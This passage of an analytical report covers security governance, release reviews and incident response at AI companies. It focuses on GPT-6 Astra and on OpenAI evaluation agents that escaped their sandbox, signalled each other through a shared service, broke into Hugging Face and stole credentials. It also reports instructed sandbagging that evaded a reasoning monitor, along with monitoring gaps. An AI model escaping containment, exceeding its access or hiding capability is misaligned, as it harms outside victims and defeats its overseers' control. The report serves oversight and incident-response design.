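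People make mistakes in triage too. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in place for longer. A company therefore has to compare the AI's error rate with that of tired analysts.

Using AI to triage alerts brings new risks. An attacker can hide instructions in a file or log entry, hoping the model sorting the alerts will follow them. If the intruder is one of the company's own agents, a similar triage model may share its blind spots. The security team can check for both problems by staging attacks and having people review a random sample of the alerts the AI closed.

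Triage also works only on activity that is monitored. One of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the most consequential agent actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal tool-use traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in this less-monitored traffic. If the monitor sampled exchanges at random at the 0.2% rate, it would have about an 18% chance of covering at least one exchange in an attack spread over 100. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

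Brockman advises other companies to introduce AI triage gradually. An agent with read-only access first reviews alerts that people have already resolved. It can then sort live alerts, and only later close narrowly defined kinds of false alarm by itself. This order lets the company compare the agent's judgement with known answers before relying on it.

### How warnings reach the board

A security chief who reports to the head of research or engineering may find it hard to tell the board that that executive is taking too much risk. Regular meetings with a board committee, without managers present, would help. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets representatives of the security team, but the company has not said whether managers attend.

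In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that no customer or partner information had been taken, and they believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

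The weights were safe, but the stolen discussions may still have been valuable. In a follow-up to its 2024 report, RAND extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A team that guarded only the research clusters would leave much of this knowledge exposed.

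Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for long-term AI risk, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he and the company disagree about why.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's human resources department had given him a formal warning for taking the memo to directors. He said the company later told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him over an alleged leak instead of warning him again. The alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI.

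OpenAI says it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. A spokesperson told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner said a major security incident had prompted him to send the memo to directors, so he may have meant a different incident.

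Outsiders cannot determine what motivated the dismissal. But an employee who believes they could be fired for warning the board is likely to keep quiet, whether or not they are right. SB 53 now protects some employees from retaliation, and individual employees would have less need to take that risk if a security chief had regular access to directors.

### Microsoft's overhaul

Microsoft's experience is better documented because a government panel investigated a 2023 theft of email from its cloud. The panel, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, included officials and private experts and published its report in April 2024.

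When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital token, signed with a secret key to prove it is genuine. Hackers linked to China had obtained a signing key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. The hackers used it to forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it paid extra for.

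The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had not automated it. The company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and had left a mistaken explanation on its website for months. The board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider pausing new features until security had substantially improved.

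Microsoft started a programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in 2024. It appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions and main security functions. By September 2024, 13 deputies formed a Cybersecurity Governance Council under the chief information security officer. This is a compromise between one security team and many, because each deputy knows a particular division while the council looks at risk across the company. Senior executives review progress every week, and the board receives an update every quarter.

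From July 2024, Microsoft also based one third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses on their cybersecurity work. Chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the preceding year, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly because of share awards, so the financial penalty was modest. The new bonus rule may matter more as a signal to managers who were previously rewarded only for shipping products.

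The progress reports describe real improvements. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved consumer token signing into better-protected hardware, which addresses the weakness behind the 2023 theft. It considered five of the programme's 28 objectives nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. But these figures measure completed work, and Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own progress. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not check the figures because the US government had dismissed its members in January 2025.

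Breaches have continued. In late 2023, just as the initiative began, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step, and used it to get into the email of senior Microsoft executives. It was too early for the reforms to have prevented this, but the breach shows how attackers can use a neglected test system to reach the rest of a company. In July 2025, attackers, including groups linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had released an incomplete fix earlier that month.

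The SharePoint attacks hit servers that customers ran themselves, so they are weak evidence about the security of Microsoft's own cloud. But they suggest that the company's products were still not reliably secure a year after it introduced a governance council and new pay rules. An AI company that copies these reforms should expect old code and forgotten accounts to cause trouble for years, and it has an added reason to find them quickly because its own agents may find them first.

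## Deciding whether to release a model

Before a release, safety staff, security engineers, executives and directors all have to judge the model within a few weeks, often with a launch date already planned. The process has seven steps. Each can fail, and most failures leave evidence that an auditor or a court could find later.

| Step | How it can fail | What the failure leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
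| Test results | Staff run short of time, or test a different version from the one customers get | Missing tests; version numbers that don't match |
| Judgement on thresholds | Reviewers read an unclear result in the convenient direction | A lower rating than the testers' notes suggest |
| Safeguards | Staff check only the attacks they already know about | Successful new attacks soon after launch |
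| Recommendation | Advisers get the reports too late to question them | A report and a recommendation with the same date |
| Decision | An executive overrules the advisers without giving reasons | A decision that differs from the advice, with no explanation on file |
| Board review | Directors hear only a summary, or hear after the launch | Minutes with no questions; a briefing dated after the announcement |
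| Conditions after release | A product team widens access without a new review | Access settings that changed with no matching approval |

This evidence exists only if the company dates and keeps its records. Outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped a step or took it without documenting it.

GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI announced several of the steps as it took them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
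|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical hacking rating, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
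| September 3 | Released Astra, with its strongest hacking functions restricted |

### Testing Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without their help. Astra got through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

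The standard tests were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of them from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

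Results from outside testers were more mixed. The security firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

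A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, but on nearly all of them when the model was Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

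Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. Sandbagging would matter little for the hacking rating, because Astra scored high enough to reach the top level anyway. It would matter more for biological weapons and AI research, where low scores kept Astra in a lower category. If a model hid its ability in those tests, there might be no sign that it had.

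### Judging the threshold

The framework's Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's most direct evidence came from only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. Someone eager to launch could have argued for the lower rating, High. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing Critical despite the delay and expense.

But OpenAI had not yet written down what a Critical model requires. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. Staff designed many of the safeguards in August, and reviewers judged them within weeks, with no earlier standard for comparison. Reviewers in that position can easily conclude that whatever the company has built is enough.

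OpenAI may also have paused less than it had promised. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. This complies with the framework only if the controls OpenAI listed on August 7 count as the adequate safeguards that a Critical rating requires. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first.

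The two-week training pause is weaker evidence of what a Critical rating can do. OpenAI later said it used those weeks to harden its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in. But Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, so its accounts of the motive differ somewhat. The largest run, on hold until August 28, was for future versions of Astra. Pausing it may have made OpenAI's research safer, but it did not make the model that customers received in September any safer.

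### Checking the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking someone without being asked.

To keep criminals from misusing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more often and added further filters. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts written to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside firms tried to get round the whole system, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new bypasses in its own searches and added defences against them.

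OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient, and in the same post described a new wave of attacks on them that was still under way. Astra went on sale two days later. These late tests may well have found nothing serious, but two days left little time to change the launch in response to a bad result. An auditor could compare the date of each finding with the date of OpenAI's judgement, and ask whether anyone had reconsidered that judgement.

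OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and left other systems within reach to test whether it would attack them without being asked. Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the executives needed that caveat before they decided, and the amendment does not show whether they had it.

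OpenAI also added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions while Astra works for customers and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so some damage may happen before it stops the task. It cannot automatically pause certain requests from other companies' software because it cannot connect them into one conversation.

The monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges is less revealing than Sol's. The UK institute found that Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model's design alarmed outside specialists. OpenAI released a model that behaved better in tests but is harder to monitor. Its overview reports both findings but doesn't explain how the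 reviewers weighed them.

### Who decided

According to the system card, which covers the final steps in one sentence, an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outsiders can only infer much of what they would like to know about the decision.

| Body | What documents show | What outsiders have to infer |
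|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Ran tests and prepared the internal Safeguards Report | Whether they wanted more time |
| SAG | Made a recommendation that drew on the report | That it favoured release, and whether it set conditions |
| Leadership | Found the safeguards sufficient | That Sam Altman or a delegate decided, as the framework provides |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Nothing in OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3 | That managers briefed it and it chose not to intervene |
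| US government | Learned of the planned delay from OpenAI | Whether it influenced the launch date |

The inference about the SSC rests on OpenAI's 2024 promise, reported by Peters in The Verge, that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The public record would be the same whether the committee asked hard questions in August and received good answers or saw a short summary on September 2.

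The government's role is similarly limited. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, but informing the administration does not amount to getting its approval.

### Conditions after release

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Wider access was planned through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

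When OpenAI asked Astra to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, the model completed 2.4% of the requests under ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On a separate set of advanced hacking requests, it fully completed only 3.5%, even under Daybreak Blue. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits to the programme. An impostor, or someone who stole a member's password, would gain much of the help that the safeguards withhold from everyone else. For this reason, OpenAI requires individual members to switch on extra account protection. Its records of approvals and logins should also reveal whether an impostor or thief has gained access.

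OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Customers with good reasons will press OpenAI to loosen the restriction, so the company needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify wider access.

A new product can change the risk even when the model stays the same. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A model that works around the clock has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers questions. The appendix at least records this change, which a company could easily skip when it isn't releasing a new model.

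Release conditions are more useful if the company can withdraw access. OpenAI has said that during a limited, monitored deployment of another model, it paused access after problems appeared, wrote new tests based on them, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the SSC affects releases is the testimony of its chair, Kolter, in the Musk trial. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", without pushback from the company. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported the same number. Kolter added that the committee had caused delays many other times by asking for information before its final review.

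There is no public information on which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The testimony came three months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so it does not cover that decision.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A director who asks for a missing test result can hold up a launch without accusing anyone of recklessness, and staff who expect the question will probably run the test earlier next time. Informal delays are also harder to verify, because a formal request should appear in the minutes, while an emailed question may leave no sign that it delayed a launch.

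The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked for little or requested delays when they would cause little disruption. Kolter spoke under oath, but he chairs the committee whose work he described.

Another witness, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors were not confident they were getting the information they needed to make decisions, according to Courthouse News. She was describing the period before Altman's brief removal in 2023. The SSC did not exist then, so both accounts may be accurate.

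The clearest case of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026, but no document attributes the decision to stop it to the SSC. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company should not make it. The next decision might be to release if a competitor were about to launch something better.

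### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. The Financial Times reported that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had encouraged this limited release. If so, the trustees had some influence over a launch even though they have no power to stop one.

Anthropic's public comments support part of this account. When the company released a safer version of Mythos in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Her remark confirms the caution, but it was about the June version and does not establish what the trustees did in April. "Encouraged" could also mean anything from intervening decisively to agreeing with a plan that managers had already made. Dated notes of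 the trustees' advice, and of management's plan before and after it, would show which of these happened.

The government soon gained more influence over release decisions. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June the administration used an emergency export control order to force Mythos and a companion model offline. OpenAI then began releasing GPT-5.6 with a preview in which the government approved each customer's access. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later caution came from inside the companies.

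### Reviews that companies skipped, rushed or disputed

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, testified in the Musk trial about a test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft had made a version of the model available there through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint review body of OpenAI and Microsoft, had assessed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but was concerned about the precedent, because a company that skips the review of a fairly harmless model may also skip it for a dangerous one.

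When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company. Her opinion is relevant to the lawsuit but doesn't address the point about India. A joint board is especially easy to bypass because one partner can start a test without telling the other. A simple technical control would help by preventing the model from running for outside users until the board had entered its approval.

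The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. Both accounts could be true if the staff completed every planned test. It is unclear whether a bad result on the last day would have postponed the launch, and the invitations sent before the results came in are weak evidence that nobody expected a bad result.

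The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company maintained that it had complied with California law.

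OpenAI's reading of the framework may be the intended one, but the company was interpreting its own rule in a case where the stricter reading would have delayed its own product. The SAG's records could show whether the group discussed the ambiguity before the launch and wrote down why it chose the narrower reading. If it did, OpenAI made a judgement that others can criticise. If the explanation first appeared when staff were writing up the release, or after the complaint, the review probably missed the problem.

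Outsiders could raise this complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's rating. The public learned about the India test and the rush before GPT-4o's release mainly because current or former employees talked. A company with vaguer rules and more discreet staff might have a cleaner public record without running better reviews.

### Whether a delay makes a release safer

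A delay shows that someone could make the company wait, but its effect on safety depends on what staff did with the time. The published figures for Astra don't show whether the delay made it safer, because they compare it with Sol, an older model. The useful comparison would be between Astra on August 7 and Astra on September 3.

Much of Astra's better behaviour probably comes from work that predates the delay. OpenAI credits it to several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training, which a company cannot redo in four weeks. Other measures date from August, such as monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. These mainly made development safer, but OpenAI modelled the monitor it runs for customers on the internal one, which is the best reason to think customers also benefited from the extra weeks. OpenAI estimates that internal monitoring adds about 20%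 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

A few records would allow a firmer answer:

- results of the same tests on the version that existed when the delay began and on the released version, with the new safeguards switched on and off;
- a list of the problems that were open at the start, with the evidence on which staff closed each one;
- the launch date that managers had planned before anyone objected;
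- the dated advice of the SAG, the leadership's decision and whatever the SSC received;
- incidents after the launch, set against what the reviewers had predicted.

Some of this information would help attackers if OpenAI published it immediately. OpenAI could give the full records to an auditor immediately and publish a summary some months later, after fixing the weaknesses they describe. For the two delays that Kolter mentioned, publishing even the names of the models, the length of each delay and the changes that followed would be a large improvement.

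Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking prompts at release, but the refusal rate for the August 7 version is missing, which makes it hard to judge what the delay achieved. If that version refused only 60% of the same prompts, the model itself improved considerably during the delay. If it already refused 90%, the extra weeks went mostly into monitoring and access controls, and the case for the delay depends on how well those work.

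## Responding to an incident

A company cannot choose when an incident happens, though it can delay releasing a model until it is satisfied with the tests. During an incident, somebody has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, pass the warning on, stop the activity, tell the people affected, find the cause and decide when work may resume. Each step can take time, lose the company money or embarrass it, so each needs someone with clear authority to decide.

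In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is an unusually well documented test of risk committees and in-house security teams. OpenAI published a 37-page report on it, and outside investigators published 91 pages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Who decides at each step

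A company could allocate the decisions like this:

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who should have the right | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether odd behaviour is worth reporting | Any employee | Automated monitors file their own reports |
| Classify | Whether it is an incident, and how severe | The responder on call, using written thresholds | Staff treat it as severe |
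| Escalate | Who has to know | Nobody, because the severity level settles it | The alert goes to the next person up |
| Stop | Whether to pause the activity | The responder on call, alone | The activity pauses after a deadline |
| Tell those affected | Whom to warn, and when | The incident leader, after taking legal advice | The warning goes out at a set time |
| Investigate | What to examine, and who does it | Someone outside the team that ran the activity | Staff preserve all the logs |
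| Restart | Whether staff have found and fixed the cause | Security and safety leaders together | The activity stays off |

As with training runs, stopping a test should be easier than restarting it, because a needless stop loses only some hours of computing, while a dangerous test left running can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Deciding what counts as an incident needs the most preparation. IANS, a firm that advises security teams, recommends clear thresholds for when unexpected behaviour by an agent becomes an incident in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Its examples include unauthorised access, scanning a network and trying to bypass controls. Without such thresholds, whoever notices something odd has to argue that it matters, often with colleagues who know the experiment better.

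The incident leader should not need the lawyers' consent to warn a victim. The legal deadlines mostly concern reports to authorities, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to tell the victim as little as possible.

Earlier planning concentrated on models that customers already use. *Deployment corrections* (2023) set out a response framework for models that developers offer through an interface, which lets them restrict access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so there was no customer access to restrict. The paper also called for a standard approach across the industry. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for standards on when and how companies share incidents of misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

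### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck began using a shared software service to leave notes for each other.

The agents later reached the internet and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

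| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert fires. On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 5 | After agents have overloaded the shared service, another alert fires and OpenAI opens a security incident |
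| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents are on the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert fires about activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping the evaluation |
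| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The dates give these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting, about May 26 | Security incident opened, July 5 | About 40 days |
| Alert of June 27 | Next alert, July 5 | 8 days |
| Alert of June 27 | Alert that exposed the agents' activity, July 19 | 22 days |
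| Agents back online, July 8 | Detection, July 19 | 11 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | OpenAI makes the link, July 20 | 4 days |

The 40-day delay is the one that a better structure could most easily have shortened, because people inside OpenAI already had the information. OpenAI opened the incident because a service had crashed. If the agents had used that service less heavily, the delay might have been longer.

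The 11-day period was the most damaging because the whole attack on Hugging Face happened during it. The agents got back online just after midnight on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, about 76 hours later. To prevent the break-in at that stage, OpenAI would have had to notice and stop the agents within those 76 hours.

Poor monitoring explains much of that delay. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. That was partly an organisational failure, because somebody has to decide which activities the monitors cover. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. A named risk owner for hacking evaluations would have had to justify that gap before the tests began.

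### Why the warnings did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident. It explains that one team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or how much it mattered that the agents were communicating.

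OpenAI's more detailed technical report suggests that the failure was wider. On June 27, the on-call staff had also worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board. By July 5, at least two groups knew about this but the leaders did not, and one of those groups was responsible for responding to alerts.

Jake Williams, an expert who works with IANS, argued that the security team clearly knew the agents were exploiting the service. He called its failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's account suggests that the knowledge was scattered, so the people who could have ordered more monitoring may not have known they needed it. That would be a different failing from ignoring a known danger, but it may be just as serious.

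OpenAI has not explained why the May sighting was not escalated. One plausible reason is that researchers often see models behave strangely and treat it as a finding to study. The June 27 decision is easier to understand. Hacking tests are expected to set off hacking alarms, so once staff had traced the alert to the test, they may have considered it explained. But the alert concerned activity in OpenAI's research network, and a test that has spread beyond its own environment needs a different response from one that only sets off alarms.

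OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarised in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, about two days after the first sighting. The plan includes employee reports as one way to detect incidents, and it has procedures for judging severity and notifying internal teams. The framework describes a model evading its developer's controls as a form of loss of control. The May sighting arguably fitted that description, and staff had a channel for reporting it. But the public summary does not specify who may stop a test.

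The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS. If that is true, a better reporting channel would help less than OpenAI hopes.

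A simple remedy would be a single log where research, safety and security staff record any agent that goes outside its permitted bounds. Whoever leads the response to an incident would have to search the log before closing the case. On July 5, searching for the shared service's name would have turned up both earlier sightings.

Such a log could become too long to be useful. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. One person could read through that many cases, but they probably came from far more raw observations, which somebody would have to group.

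### The restart on July 7

In the two days after they opened the incident, the responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Evaluations then resumed, and within about a day the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

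The responders seem to have treated the incident mainly as a server compromise, and they repaired the server. But the agents still had impossible tasks and plenty of time, and they had already learned to look for help outside their sandbox. OpenAI has conceded that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment.

The most instructive decision in the case was to restart the test. Stopping on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did stop the test on July 5 and the agents escaped again soon after it resumed. A pause only helps if someone uses it to find out why the agents acted as they did.

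OpenAI's published account does not identify who approved the restart. If a safety researcher's approval had been required, the researcher would probably have asked what the agents were trying to do and whether they would try it again. Reading a sample of the agents' reasoning might have been enough to answer both questions, since they wrote quite openly about what they were doing. During the later attack, one agent noted that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized".

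Rebuilding the server and closing the loophole would normally give responders a sound reason to resume, and OpenAI needed the test results to decide on safeguards for its models. The risk is also clearer in hindsight than it was on July 7. But a restart rule exists for times when the repair looks complete and people want to get back to work.

OpenAI was much more cautious after July 20. It considered each type of work separately and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking evaluations to resume. In late August, some research was slowly restarting while other work waited for further upgrades.

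### The hours after the July 19 alert

The agents were still active on July 19, now inside OpenAI's own systems. An alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Alert about unusual activity involving the shared service |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
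| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

The agents took most of these steps after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the stolen secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The hours between the alert and the first stop were dangerous because an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the company's monitoring.

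Part of the delay may have been unavoidable. The alert concerned unusual requests, and staff only later connected it to ExploitGym. Even a responder with full authority to stop the test would first have had to identify it.

Stopping everything took longer still. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20 and had reportedly shut down all work with the experimental model's family by July 23. It then found another copy running and shut that down on July 29. A company needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running, because the right to stop a model is of limited use if nobody can find every copy.

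### Telling Hugging Face and the others

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, so the four days OpenAI took to link the intrusion to its evaluation did not prolong that attack. But if OpenAI had made the link on July 17, it would probably have stopped the evaluation before agents took over part of its own systems on July 19.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and told Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the address of OpenAI's shared service appeared in its own evidence. If Hugging Face already had that evidence on July 17, the two security teams could have discovered the connection then by talking to each other. A company that runs hacking tests could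 routinely compare its own recent activity with any attack by unidentified AI agents.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The detailed timeline partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's own alert exposed what the agents were doing in its systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's announcement and evidence to recognise the outside victim.

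The agents also used accounts on four other online services during the attack. They only read from two, and used the other two to relay traffic and store data. On July 28 OpenAI was still promising to notify service owners directly. Small account holders, unlike Hugging Face, are unlikely to have a security team that would notice, so a prompt warning from OpenAI matters more to them.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

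OpenAI announced four changes to its incident response plan in August 2026:

- **Severity triggers.** Certain behaviour will require escalation, such as trying to leave a test environment or communicating with agents in other runs without permission.
- **An escalation protocol.** It will govern how staff sort and pass on warnings, whether a monitor or an employee raised them.
- **Named teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other staff must join the response.
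- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

These changes closely match what went wrong. But in August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers and had not published the names or job titles of the people who would hold the decision rights.

OpenAI had made more progress on its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

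On June 27, staff considered whether they needed to stop the test and decided that they didn't. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. The alert was accurate because agents were moving through the research network, so staff would have had to pause the test even if they thought it harmless.

This only works if someone classifies the alert as severe. A hacking test produces many alerts, and staff who grow tired of pausing runs will be tempted to raise the threshold for severity. The severity triggers therefore matter more than the 30 minutes, and someone other than the team running the tests should control them.

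The rule might also have helped on July 19. If the alert had counted as severe, staff would have received it by about 12:33 and paused the activity by about 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. This estimate assumes that OpenAI applies the rule to alerts from its security tool as well as those from its reasoning monitors, and that staff could have identified the right test in time.

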